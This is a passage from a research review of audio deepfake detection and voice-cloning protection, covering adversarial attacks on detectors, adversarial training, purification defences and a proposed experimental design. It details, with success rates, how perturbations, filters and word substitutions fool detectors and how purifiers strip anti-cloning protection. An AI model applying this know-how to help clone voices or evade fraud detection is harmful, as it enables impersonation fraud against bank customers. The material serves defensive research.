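If the attacker cannot see the detector, a much larger share of fakes must be perturbed before retraining lowers the overall error rate. Kawa and colleagues also computed perturbations on one detector and used them against another. With perturbations from SpecRNet, a detector of similar size, retraining reduced LCNN's average EER only from 20.0 to 13.1 per cent. By the same calculation, about half of all fakes would have to be perturbed for retraining to help. Perturbations from a much larger detector,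 RawNet3, had little effect on the original LCNN, and retraining raised the average EER from 5.7 to 9.6 per cent. The retrained detector makes more errors even with no attack, so it performs worse than the original against weak attacks.

These experiments support claim B, but with a drawback under claim C. They used the same generation methods for training and testing, so they provide no evidence about new generators.

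### Twelve detectors and eight attacks

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared twelve detectors on five collections of fake speech. They trained the detectors on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, and also tested them on WaveFake and ASVspoof 5, which includes adversarial attacks. They also used eight attacks of their own. Four computed a perturbation against the detector, and the other four simply shifted the pitch, filtered the audio, added noise or quantised it.

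Without an attack, the average EER was 30 per cent for the six detectors that take a waveform as input and 19 per cent for the six that take a spectrogram. PGD raised these averages to 87 and 62 per cent. The simple alterations also raised the average EER, to between 42 and 53 per cent. Quantisation was one of these alterations, although it was the best existing defence for AASIST in Kayhan and Yan's experiments. Quantising the audio may harm a detector's accuracy more than it helps if the detector has not learned to handle quantised audio.

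Uddin, Farooq and Malik then retrained four of the better detectors on attacked audio. The results appear to cover only attacked recordings, averaged over all the attacks. If so, the two spectrogram-based detectors, FFD and CORE, recovered completely on the three collections used in training. After retraining, their average EERs on attacked audio from these collections were 6 and 7 per cent, compared with 12 and 14 per cent on unattacked audio before retraining. On WaveFake, which was not used in training, their EERs on attacked audio were 25 and 30 per cent, compared with 4 and 8 per cent on unattacked audio before retraining.

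Retraining therefore helped much more on familiar collections than on a new one, WaveFake. Retraining may have made the detectors worse at recognising WaveFake's generators, or the attacks may have remained effective on that collection. Testing the retrained detectors on unperturbed WaveFake recordings would distinguish between these explanations, but the benchmark does not report such a test.

### SHIELD and attacks by a generative model

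Newer attacks train a generative model to alter fakes, instead of computing a separate perturbation for each recording. *SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 attack of this kind that reduced detection accuracy almost to zero. In the paper's own version, the model is trained to keep its output close to the original fake while fooling both a second network and a group of detectors. On ASVspoof 2019, one generative model cut RawNet3's accuracy from 99.92 to 0.32 per cent, while another left it at 99.21 per cent.

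The SHIELD defence passes each incoming recording through its own generative model and compares the output with the input. Genuine speech should differ noticeably from its regenerated version, because only the regenerated version carries a generator's traces. Fake speech altered by an attack already carries such traces, so the input and output should be more alike. A network learns to tell these two kinds of input-output pair apart.

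When the attack and the defence used different generative models, SHIELD's average accuracy was 98.6 to 98.9 per cent on three collections. Uddin, Khan and colleagues also tested the earlier defences. The SENet defence from 2020 reached 53 to 68 per cent, and the LCNN defence from 2022 reached 60 to 85 per cent. Adversarial training against computed perturbations evidently gave limited protection against attacks that use generative models.

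SHIELD's tests included only genuine speech and attacked fakes. SHIELD might also flag an ordinary TTS fake because it too comes from a generator, and that would support claim A. But SHIELD may have learned the traces of the attack models. All three were adapted from software for repairing or enhancing audio, so a genuine call that a phone had cleaned up might contain similar traces. Testing SHIELD on unattacked fakes and on enhanced genuine speech would settle both points. The training data also came from all three test collections, so even the results for attacked fakes are weak evidence of how SHIELD would perform on recordings from elsewhere.

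### Better detection of new generators

Two sets of experiments tested detectors on both perturbed fakes and unperturbed fakes from generators not used in training. In the earlier set, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (*I Can Hear You*, 2025) trained RawNet3 on 1.3 million recordings and tested it on fakes from seven new sources, including commercial voice generators and social media.

Frequency-selective adversarial training (F-SAT) builds on the finding that RawNet3 depends heavily on high frequencies, which an attacker can alter without people noticing. It therefore perturbs only frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz and leaves the phase unchanged. The detector trains on both the original and perturbed audio, with the perturbed audio weighted one tenth as heavily.

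They also tried ordinary data augmentation, which applies randomly chosen alterations, such as noise and filtering, to the training recordings without computing anything against the detector. The results, in per cent, separate its effect from that of adversarial training:

| Training of RawNet3 | Genuine speech accepted, no attack | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, waveform attack | Fakes caught, frequency attack |
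|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.1 | 75.9 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| With augmentation | 97.6 | 94.7 | 66.1 | 57.3 |
| With augmentation and adversarial training on the waveform | 94.7 | 82.5 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| With augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 91.5 |

Training with both augmentation and F-SAT raised the share of unperturbed fakes caught by 20.5 percentage points over standard training. Augmentation alone accounts for 18.8 of those points. The remaining 1.7 points are about 27 of the roughly 1,600 fakes from new sources, and the gap could plausibly differ in another training run. Conventional adversarial training on the waveform did 12 points worse than augmentation alone.

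F-SAT's contribution to robustness is much clearer. It raised detection of perturbed fakes from 66.1 to 88.0 per cent under one attack and from 57.3 to 91.5 per cent under the other. However, these attacks took only two steps, so an attacker who used more steps would probably do better.

The choice of frequencies strongly affected detection. When Zhang and colleagues used F-SAT to perturb all frequencies from 0 to 8 kHz, the detector caught only 81.8 per cent of unperturbed fakes. They suggest that perturbing a wider range distorts more of the features the detector needs.

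### A gain that augmentation did not match

A later study that builds on the idea behind F-SAT provides stronger evidence for a shared benefit. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a detector on the speech recogniser Whisper, keeping its encoder fixed and training its decoder to output a label instead of a transcript. Their training method, Mel-BAP, applies five steps of PGD to Whisper's input mel spectrogram, again only between 4 and 8 kHz.

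The most relevant test used 50,000 fakes from commercial generators absent from training and 37,854 genuine recordings, with no perturbations:

| Training of the smaller Whisper detector | EER on new generators, per cent |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.19 |
| Mel-BAP (4–8 kHz) | 0.91 |
| The same perturbation method over 0–8 kHz | 1.15 |
| The same perturbation method over 0–4 kHz | 1.28 |
| Ordinary augmentation (noise, speed and volume) | 2.33 |

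Mel-BAP reduced the EER by about a quarter, or about 140 fewer missed fakes out of 50,000. With so many recordings, the choice of test samples is unlikely to explain the difference. Variation between training runs might explain it, and Cui, Zhu and colleagues report no error bars that would rule this out. For a larger version of Whisper, the EER fell less, from 0.95 to 0.87 per cent, and training that version with one PGD step instead of five raised the EER to 1.02 per cent.

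Ordinary augmentation nearly doubled the EER, so it does not explain this improvement, but the augmentation may have been poorly chosen. It used the same kinds of noise, speed and volume changes as a separate robustness test, yet the augmented detector did worse on that test (4.68 per cent) than the detector with standard training (3.57 per cent). Augmentation normally helps most with the distortions it includes, so these settings were probably too harsh. In the F-SAT experiments, a better-chosen mixture of augmentations produced nearly all of the improvement.

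It is also unclear whether Mel-BAP needs adversarial perturbations. Perturbing the full frequency range with the same method barely changed the EER, so the benefit depended on disturbing the high frequencies. Adding random noise of the same size to that band, or blanking the band out in some training recordings, might also stop the detector from relying too much on fragile high-frequency traces, but the experiments tested neither. If random noise worked as well, the improvement would come from data augmentation and owe little to adversarial defence research.

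Cui, Zhu and colleagues tested perturbed fakes too, but only with a larger system that combines Mel-BAP with a feature-selection module. Under a PGD attack, its EER was 3.81 per cent, compared with 11.42 per cent for the basic detector. When the attacker confined the perturbation to frequencies below 4 kHz, outside the band used in training, the EERs were 7.93 and 22.10 per cent. The complete system is clearly more robust, but these tests do not isolate Mel-BAP's contribution.

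F-SAT and Mel-BAP have a practical limit for a bank, because conventional phone calls carry almost nothing above 3.4 kHz. The traces and perturbations that these methods deal with would not reach a detector on such a line. Retraining could still help if it taught the detector to depend less on high frequencies, but this would need testing on phone audio. Unlike purification, retraining adds no delay when the detector is in use, though Mel-BAP roughly doubled the training time for the larger Whisper model.

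### An adversary that picks ordinary distortions

The term "adversarial learning" can also describe training without any computed perturbation. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) presents *ROGUE*, a system in which a language model selects which existing detectors to run on a recording and combines their results. An adversary chooses from a list of ordinary distortions, such as compression, pitch shifting and noise, and learns to favour those that cause the most mistakes. Training is still a min-max problem, but the inner search covers this short list instead of every small perturbation d.

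Li and colleagues trained the system on WaveFake and tested it on undistorted recordings from eight other collections. Average accuracy was 95 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a version trained without the opponent. On CodecFake, accuracy rose from 78 to 87 per cent. The system also became more accurate on distorted audio, but the main tests did not include perturbations computed to fool it.

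The comparison does not separate the effect of the opponent's choices from the effect of simply training on distorted audio. The right control would be a version trained on the same distortions in random order, which is ordinary augmentation. The system also did no better than the two best individual detectors in the test, open-source models that each averaged 97 per cent on the same eight collections.

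## How purifiers weaken protection against voice cloning

Claim D concerns an earlier stage of the fraud than the other three claims. Before calling a bank in a customer's voice, a fraudster needs recordings of that voice, which the customer may have published in a podcast or conference talk. If the customer added a protective perturbation to the recordings before publishing them, people still recognise the speaker, but cloning software extracts a description of a different voice.

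A purifier that works as intended can undo this defence. The fraudster downloads the protected podcast, purifies it and gives the result to the cloning software. Suppose a bank's speaker verifier accepts similarity scores above 0.70, and a clone made from the unprotected podcast scores 0.80. Protection might lower the clone's score to 0.45, but purifying the protected podcast before cloning might raise it to 0.74, and the bank would accept the clone.

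### AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard

The first known perturbation against voice conversion, usually called AttackVC, comes from Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Your Voice*. The systems they studied contain a speaker encoder E, which reduces a recording to a speaker embedding. The most practical of their three variants changes that embedding by solving

minimise ‖E(x + d) − E(y)‖ − 0.1 · ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖, subject to |d| < ε

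where x is the speaker's recording, y is a recording of someone else, and ε limits the perturbation d. The first term pulls the embedding towards the other person's voice, and the second pushes it away from the speaker's own. In listening tests with one conversion system, at least 70 per cent of votes expressed certainty that the protected and original recordings came from the same person. Between 41 and 58 per cent expressed certainty that the converted speech came from a different person.

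A speaker cannot know which cloning software a fraudster will use. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) therefore computes each perturbation against four speaker encoders. A perturbation computed against only one encoder stopped 99.6 per cent of one system's clones from passing speaker verification, but had no effect on clones from YourTTS or the commercial service ElevenLabs. Perturbations computed against all four stopped between 97.7 and 100 per cent of clones from each of the five systems tested, including ElevenLabs.

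VoiceGuard, which is unrelated to WaveGuard, adds its perturbation directly to the waveform. AttackVC perturbs a spectrogram, and Li, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue in *Voice Guard* that rebuilding a waveform from the spectrogram weakens the protection. VoiceGuard also uses a model of human hearing to keep the perturbation beneath louder sounds that mask it. It succeeded with 86 per cent of recordings against one conversion system and 94 per cent against another. Perturbations computed on the second system succeeded only 52 per cent of the time against the first.

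### Why simple transforms do little

Yu, Zhai and Zhang anticipated that a cloner might try to remove the perturbation, so they tested AntiFake against four of WaveGuard's transforms. The protection remained mostly effective. Frequency filtering weakened it the most, but also degraded the speech so badly that none of the resulting clones passed speaker verification.

Yu, Zhai and Zhang explain this by the different aims of the two kinds of perturbation. An attack on a speech recogniser usually has to produce one particular phrase, such as "open the front door", and fails if a transform changes the transcript to anything else. A protective perturbation can succeed by moving the embedding anywhere far enough from the speaker's real one, so it may still work after a transform removes half of it. WaveGuard's success against attacks on transcripts therefore gives little reason to expect its transforms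 to undo voice protection. But they also warn that more advanced purifiers might do so.

### Six cloning systems and five purifiers

Fan and colleagues tested that possibility in *De-AntiFake*. They used three TTS systems (YourTTS, SV2TTS and Tortoise) and three voice conversion systems (DiffVC, OpenVoice and SeedVC) to clone 25 speakers from audiobook recordings, with five recordings per speaker. Of the 750 clones from unprotected recordings, they kept the 739 that at least one of two speaker verifiers accepted as the real speaker. They then protected the recordings with AttackVC, AntiFake or VoiceGuard, cloned the voices again, and counted how many clones each verifier still accepted.

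Without purification, each protection kept the average acceptance rate for clones below 20 per cent. The simulated cloner then tried five existing sets of purification methods, without knowing which protection the speaker had used. The table gives the percentage of clones accepted, averaged over all protections and cloning systems. Where a set contained several methods, the table gives the result for the most effective one.

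| Treatment of the protected recording before cloning | Accepted by the first verifier | Accepted by the second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10 | about 10 |
| WaveGuard (mel inversion) | 24.6 | 14.8 |
| SpeakerGuard (transformations for speaker recognition) | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| WavePurifier | 41.9 | 39.4 |
| AudioPure | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Fan and colleagues' own purifier | 71.1 | 81.8 |

The fifth existing method, DualPure, is a purifier for spoken commands. Both verifiers accepted less than 10 per cent of the cloned speech after its use, so it helped the cloner no more than skipping purification would have.

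The test used only 25 speakers, all from one collection of audiobooks, so the exact percentages might differ for other voices. But AudioPure raised acceptance about sixfold, far too much to attribute to the choice of speakers. Fan and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare clones with the original speakers, and they found that clones from purified recordings sounded more like the speaker than clones from protected ones.

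Fan and colleagues trained AudioPure and WavePurifier further before testing them, using audiobook speech from the same collection as the test recordings but from different speakers. The experiment shows that purifiers built to defend speech recognition can undo voice protection after some retraining, which any moderately skilled cloner could do. The released versions might be less effective.

WaveGuard's other transforms had even less effect than mel inversion on the second verifier. Quantisation, the best existing defence for the AASIST detector in Kayhan and Yan's experiments, left acceptance almost unchanged, at 11.4 and 12.4 per cent. After linear predictive coding, the second verifier accepted only 2.6 per cent of clones. This transform replaces the sound source with noise, so it probably damages the voice the cloner wants to copy.

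Some of the protections failed even without a purifier. AttackVC and VoiceGuard did not work against SeedVC, which takes information about the speaker from other audio features as well as its speaker encoder. AntiFake had not been computed against the encoders in SeedVC or OpenVoice, and the verifiers accepted between 33 and 46 per cent of the clones those systems made. This protection was much weaker than AntiFake's against ElevenLabs in 2023. In these cases, purification sometimes made cloning less successful. For example, WavePurifier cut the second verifier's acceptance of OpenVoice clones from 40.5 to 19.0 per cent.

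### Why the voice comes back only partly

Even with AudioPure, more than a third of the clones failed, possibly because some of the perturbation survived or because the purifier damaged the voice.

Fan and colleagues purified unprotected recordings as well as protected ones, and found evidence that purification itself damages speech. After purification, the two sets had similar embeddings, so most of the perturbation's effect was gone. But both sets of embeddings had moved away from those of the original recordings, and the embeddings of different speakers had moved closer together. The purified speech also sounded muffled.

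Existing purifiers are designed for classifiers, which need only coarse information. A classifier can still recognise the word "seven" in a slightly blurred recording. A cloning system has to reproduce the fine details of a voice, so it copies the blur or fills in the missing details with generic ones. Acceptance rose and then fell as the number of purification steps increased, so too much purification was harmful, as it was with AudioPure on spoken digits.

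AudioPure's results depend heavily on the form of audio it purifies. The version in the table purifies the waveform. A second version, which purifies a spectrogram with only 32 frequency bands, gave acceptance rates of 9.0 and 4.3 per cent. Thirty-two bands are enough to identify a spoken command, but cloning systems typically use 80 or more.

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different privacy attack, in which someone tries to identify the speaker in an anonymised recording. Most purifiers weakened the perturbations that hinder this attack, but also introduced distortions that made the attack less effective.

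This damage still gives speakers some protection, but they cannot rely on it. Fan and colleagues' own purifier reduced the distortion, and the second verifier then accepted more than 80 per cent of the clones. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a TTS model, reports that the same purifier cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97 to 41 per cent.

### Protection that anticipates purification

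Designers of protective perturbations have responded by making them harder to remove. *RoVo* (2025) reports that speech enhancement software can remove AntiFake's perturbation and restore the speaker's characteristics. It perturbs an internal representation of the speech instead of the audio signal, so that the change is harder to separate from the voice. *SafeSpeech* (2025) also protects against cloners who train their software on the victim's recordings, and reports that this protection survives removal attempts. *SceneGuard* (2025) argues that compression and noise reduction weaken inaudible perturbations too easily. It instead adds audible background noise that suits the scene, on the hypothesis that software cannot remove this noise without degrading the speech.

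In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) independently tested SafeSpeech against 18 recent cloning systems. SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC disrupted most of these systems more than the other protections did. Even after the researchers cleaned SPEC-protected recordings with DEMUCS, a widely used noise remover, the clones in most cases resembled the speaker less than clones made from unprotected recordings.

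Protection that survives DEMUCS helps speakers whose recordings reach a careless cloner, but DEMUCS is designed to remove ordinary noise and reverberation, not adversarial perturbations. Results in *De-AntiFake* varied so widely between purifiers that surviving one is weak evidence of surviving the others. The comparison also lacks a control in which DEMUCS processes unprotected recordings, so DEMUCS itself may have caused some of the lost resemblance.

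Tests against diffusion purifiers are still uncommon. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) lists the robustness tests for ten protection methods, which include compression, filtering and several noise removers, but no diffusion purifier. It concludes that many methods withstand ordinary transmission but do not account for purification by neural networks. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) focuses instead on speed and sound quality, with a method that computes protection up to 45 times faster than earlier ones.

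An exception is *MUTE* (2026), which tested its protection against WavePurifier. *MUTE* protects against software that animates a talking face, so its results are only indirect evidence about voice cloning. It concentrates the perturbation in the loudest parts of the speech, where removing it would damage the voice most. *MUTE* reports that the protection remained effective, although WavePurifier weakened it more than the other treatments did. The score for how well generated lip movements matched the speech, where lower means stronger protection, was 1.53 after DEMUCS and 3.49 after WavePurifier.

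A speaker could also design the perturbation to withstand a particular purifier. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC and DiffVC, giving the protector full knowledge of their purifier. After purification, the second verifier still accepted more than 80 per cent of the clones. They had to approximate the gradients, so a better calculation might produce stronger protection. But speakers must choose a perturbation before they publish a recording, while a cloner can keep the recording and try any purifier released later.

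### Consequences for the four claims

For claim D, the evidence is that a purifier for speech recognition does not make a voice harder to clone, and AudioPure made protected voices much easier to clone. A bank that purifies incoming calls does not weaken its customers' protection, because it does not alter the recordings they have published. But a podcast platform that purified every upload could make its users' voices easier to clone, because fraudsters would get recordings with the protection already removed.

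The experiments give claim B some indirect support. The perturbations targeted speaker encoders, yet purifiers from speech recognition removed much of their effect. This suggests that purification does not depend heavily on the model under attack. Claim B also requires a fake-speech detector to classify the purified audio correctly, but Fan and colleagues did not test one.

Claims A and C are about what happens to fake speech, but the purifiers in *De-AntiFake* processed only genuine speech, before cloning. A clone made from a purified recording still comes from a speech generator and may carry the usual traces of synthesis. How easily a detector can find those traces depends on the generator. When Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from their 18 systems, the median equal error rate ranged from 0.67 per cent for OZSpeech to 41.33 per cent for Qwen3-TTS.

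## Designing a test of transfer: recordings, attacks and controls

None of the experiments described so far tests claims A, B and C together on current fakes. A test of all three would vary whether the speech is real or synthetic, whether it carries a perturbation, and whether the defence is running. That makes eight combinations, and testing each claim requires comparing particular ones.

### Eight combinations of speech, perturbation and defence

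| Recording | What the tester learns with the defence off | What the tester learns with the defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech, unperturbed | How often the existing system rejects genuine callers | How often genuine callers are rejected or flagged once the defence runs |
| Synthetic speech, unperturbed | Which ordinary fakes already get through | Which ordinary fakes the defence flags (claim A), and whether the detector now misses more of them (claim C) |
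| Real speech, perturbed | How a perturbation alone affects the system | Whether the defence reacts to perturbations even when nothing is synthetic |
| Synthetic speech, perturbed | Which fakes get through because of the perturbation | Which of those the system catches again (claim B) |

For claim A, the tester compares real and synthetic speech, both unperturbed, with the defence on. For claim C, the tester compares the detector's results on unperturbed recordings with the defence on and off, separately for real and synthetic speech. For claim B, the tester makes the same on-off comparison on perturbed fakes, using the detector's results before the attack as the benchmark. Claim D needs its own experiment because it concerns recordings of the victim before anyone uses them to clone the voice.

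The test needs perturbed real speech, even though a genuine caller has no reason to add a perturbation, because it helps show whether a defence detects synthesis or only the perturbation. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 recordings of each kind through a defence, which flags 40 real recordings, 45 fakes, 900 perturbed real recordings and 910 perturbed fakes. Someone who tested only ordinary real speech and perturbed fakes would report that the defence catches 91 per cent of fakes with 4 per cent false alarms. The results for unperturbed fakes and perturbed real speech show that it detects perturbations and hardly responds to synthesis.

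Some of the perturbed real speech should carry attacks on the speech recogniser, which the defence was built to stop. If the defence fails against these, it is probably installed incorrectly and the other results mean little. The rest should carry attacks on the fake-speech detector, made with the same method and size limit as those on the perturbed fakes, but aimed at the label "fake" instead of "real". The attack used in *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) stops as soon as the detector labels a recording real, so without this change it would usually leave genuine speech untouched.

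Published studies tend to omit whole categories of recordings. The original tests of WaveGuard, temporal dependency and FraudWhistler included no ordinary synthetic speech, and SHIELD's tests included no unperturbed fakes. Kayhan and Yan perturbed only fakes, as did Liu, Chen and colleagues, who tested no defence. A new experiment would therefore have to create much of its own perturbed real speech.

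### Benchmarks and recordings from the wild

ASVspoof 2019 is useful mainly for checking that a detector is set up correctly. Many detectors have published results on it, so a tester whose copy of AASIST gets an equal error rate (EER) far from the usual 0.8 per cent knows something is wrong. The evaluation set has 7,355 real and 63,882 spoofed recordings (Elabid and Arar, 2026, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*). The spoofed ones come from 13 attacks, two of which reuse algorithms from the training set. The source recordings are studio-quality speech from about 100 people, and the generators date from 2018 or earlier.

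ASVspoof 5 is larger and more varied. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026, *ASVspoof 5*) built it from audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers had recorded at home on their own equipment. It has 32 attack algorithms, with eight in the training set, eight in the development set and 16 in the evaluation set. Seven of the evaluation attacks are adversarial, the first in the ASVspoof series.

These attacks are filters applied to finished fakes. Malafide targets a fake-speech detector, and Malacopula targets a speaker verifier. The attacker trains a filter once and can apply it to many recordings, whereas Carlini and Wagner's method computes a new perturbation for each recording. A purifier designed to remove faint added noise may not undo a filter, so a test of claim B should include both added noise and filters. ASVspoof 5 applies the filters only to fakes.

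The best detectors leave little room for improvement on this benchmark. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports an EER of 0.14 per cent, compared with 29.12 per cent for the AASIST baseline. Overall figures also hide large differences between attacks, so a tester should give results for each attack. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports 3.60 per cent overall for its detector, but between 0.48 and 7.74 per cent for individual attacks.

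Some datasets collect fakes that people circulated, rather than fakes that researchers generated for a benchmark. In-the-Wild has 19,963 real and 11,816 fake recordings of public figures. Deepfake-Eval-2024 gathers fakes from social media, detection platforms and public submissions. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* reports that the AUC of audio detectors was about 50 per cent lower on this dataset than on earlier benchmarks. Such recordings make a good final check on realism. They are less suitable for the main experiment, because the tester often cannot tell which generator made a fake or obtain matching real speech.

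### Generators held out of training

Detectors tend to overfit to familiar generators, so the main set of fake recordings should come from current systems that were not used to train or tune anything under test.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained a detector on fakes from three cloning systems. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83 per cent on new speakers cloned by the same three systems and 24.84 per cent on a set with eight unfamiliar systems. The second set had only 326 recordings, mostly from closed systems or public demonstrations, so differences in recording quality may explain part of the increase.

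Other studies found similar results. In *RTCFake* (2026), Xue, Yi and colleagues trained one detector design on eight public collections in turn and tested each version on fakes from ten recent systems. The EERs ranged from 29.56 to 51.15 per cent, compared with 5.42 per cent when they trained it on their own recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), another paper from the vendor of ARCAS, reports results for 11 downloadable detectors on current clips. Nine of them each classified between 47.63 and 62.89 per cent of the clips correctly, where chance is 50 per cent. One of the detectors labelled every clip fake.

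Testing a detector on generators it wasn't trained on may not be enough, because they can share a vocoder with the training attacks. The three parts of ASVspoof 5 have no attacks in common, but all eight training attacks use the vocoder HiFi-GAN, and so do six of the nine ordinary TTS and voice conversion attacks in the evaluation set. When Wang, Delgado and colleagues compared related attacks, changing the vocoder seemed to alter the speech more than changing how the system predicted pitch and rhythm. A strict test would include some fakes whose vocoder or codec is also new to the detector.

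If developers have retrained a purifier on spoofed speech, as Kayhan and Yan did, that training data must exclude speech from the test generators too. Large pretrained models can also have been trained on speakers in the test set without anyone noticing. The ASVspoof 5 organisers barred models trained on LibriLight, an audiobook collection that shares speakers with their evaluation set.

### Fakes for the ear, the verifier and the detector

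A fake that deceives a person may fail against a speaker verifier, and the reverse is also common. Wang, Delgado and colleagues measured each attack against a verifier, against AASIST and against software that predicts how natural a recording would sound to listeners. In this table, a higher EER means a more successful attack. When the EER is above 50 per cent, the model tends to score the fakes as more genuine than real speech.

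| Attack in ASVspoof 5 | EER of the speaker verifier, per cent | EER of AASIST, per cent | EER of the naturalness score, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A13, voice conversion | 1.49 | 14.43 | 7.81 |
| A12, speech spliced from recorded fragments | 37.10 | 78.90 | 1.82 |
| A29, the TTS system XTTS | 31.88 | 8.93 | 49.60 |
| A17, the TTS system ZMM-TTS | 44.64 | 16.44 | 43.07 |
| A18, A17 with a Malafide filter | 34.28 | 50.02 | 9.16 |

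A13 poses little threat to a bank, because the verifier rejects its voices about as reliably as it rejects other people's. Stopping A13 would therefore not be evidence that a defence works. A12's spliced speech sounds poor but gets past both automatic systems, so the test should also include old methods.

Commercial speech generators and those built on language models are the best choice for fakes aimed at human listeners. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 generators. Listeners recognised between 61.3 and 65.9 per cent of fakes from these two groups, compared with about 76 per cent from older and flow-matching generators. They accepted 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7 per cent in a 2021 study, so a listening test needs real speech too.

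Fakes aimed at a verifier should copy the voices of enrolled speakers. Hong and colleagues set their verifier to accept only one impostor in 10,000, and it still accepted 43.1 per cent of clones from the voice conversion system RVC and 82.7 per cent from the text-to-speech system Bert-VITS2.

The Malafide filter in A18 made the AASIST detector useless, but it also made the fakes sound much less natural, and fewer of them passed the verifier. Perturbations computed for each recording can preserve more of the voice. Liu, Chen and colleagues perturbed 100 fakes from each of three collections. Their attack had success rates near 100 per cent on two of the collections, and most listeners thought the original and perturbed fakes were the same person.

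A change of wording can also fool a detector. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, replaced a few words with synonyms before synthesising each sentence. In one case, changing "successful" to "good" raised the detector's estimate that the speech was genuine from 3.6 to 80.5 per cent. With voices from OpenAI's TTS, the attack reduced a commercial detector's accuracy on fakes from 95 to 32 per cent. These fakes help test the limits of claim B because the attacker tunes them against the detector without adding a perturbation that a purifier could remove.

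### Checking that each fake works

Before switching on the defence, the tester should confirm that every fake gets past the undefended system. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 clones. The recogniser transcribes them correctly and the verifier accepts 700, which become the fakes for claims A and C. The detector flags 500 of these 700. After perturbation, it misses 450 of the 500, and the verifier still accepts 420 of those 450, which are the successful attacks for claim B.

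The test of claim C should keep the 200 clones that the detector missed from the start, so that it can record gains in detection as well as losses. The tester should publish the count at every stage, because a purifier that stops 90 per cent of successful attacks may have stopped 378 out of 420 or only 18 out of 20.

### Controls and the shortcuts they rule out

Real speech has to pass through the same defence as the fakes. Otherwise, a detector could tell them apart by the processing alone. When Abdullah and colleagues passed both real and fake speech through neural codecs, detectors made more errors on ASVspoof 2019. If the researchers had processed only the fakes, the codecs might have appeared to improve detection.

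The original files also need to match in format and bitrate. With ordinary compression such as MP3, AASIST's EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 0.91 per cent at 96 kilobits per second to 13.13 per cent at 12. A mismatch can also reveal which files are fake without any analysis of the sound. In one collection of fake videos, *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) found that file size relative to duration separated real from fake with an AUC above 0.91.

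Silence is the best-documented shortcut in speech. Real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences at the beginning and end than fakes do. Elabid and Arar trained small detectors on each of the 12 layers of a speech network, with and without these silences, and tested each detector on both kinds of recording. When they trimmed only the test recordings, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. A defence that cleans up background noise could disturb the same cue. A tester might then conclude that the defence had destroyed traces of synthesis when it had only removed a quirk of the dataset.

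Wang, Delgado and colleagues dealt with several shortcuts together. Some of their generators always scaled the loudest sample to the same value, and others produced recordings of unusual length. The researchers gave every evaluation recording the same peak level, trimmed the silences at random points and took an excerpt of four to ten seconds. They then checked how well each property alone could separate real from fake, and found that the two groups overlapped almost completely. Any tester can repeat this check, and the recordings are not ready if duration or loudness alone gives an EER well below 50 per cent.

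The real and fake recordings should also have the same wording. Ideally, each person would read the same sentences that the generators speak in that person's voice. Nguyen and colleagues found that fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 training data have longer and less predictable transcripts than the real recordings. This matters especially for WaveGuard, because an unusual sentence gives the recogniser more chances to transcribe a word differently after a transform.

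The real and fake recordings both need a range of accents and background noise. If all the real speakers have a familiar accent and call from quiet rooms, we will learn little about false alarms among other customers. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one example to follow. It uses more than 100,000 recordings in several languages, including Singapore English, with noise, echo and compression. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, moderately loud noise raised a detector's EER from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent, and training with distorted audio reduced it to 2.55 per cent.

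Two further comparisons show whether the defence itself is responsible for any improvement. Running a plain fake-speech detector alone on the same recordings shows whether the defence adds anything to a tool the buyer could install anyway. Replacing the defence with a simple low-pass filter or a little random noise shows whether any mild processing would have worked as well.

### Files, phone calls and loudspeakers

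The tester should run the experiment first on digital files, where the attacker has the most control, and then over the channels that the product will face, applying the defence after the channel. The tester also has to check again that each attack still works after passing through the channel, because a phone line or a room may remove a perturbation before it reaches the defence.

ASVspoof 5 includes a condition that simulates complete calls to a call centre, using measurements from real devices and lines. Real calls are a better test of the final system because they add unpredictable faults such as lost data. Xue and colleagues sent recordings through Zoom, WeChat, Telegram and four other services and paired each received recording with its original. A detector trained on the originals had an EER of 5.42 per cent on untransmitted files and an average of 13.79 per cent after transmission,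 ranging from 6.79 to 20.40 per cent across services.

Playback through a loudspeaker can be more damaging. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded real and fake speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's EER rose from 4.7 to 18.2 per cent. The detector still accepted 97.7 per cent of the real recordings, but its accuracy on fakes from each of four TTS systems fell by 29 to 42 percentage points. Adding noise directly to the files had little effect, so noise alone does not explain the drop in accuracy.

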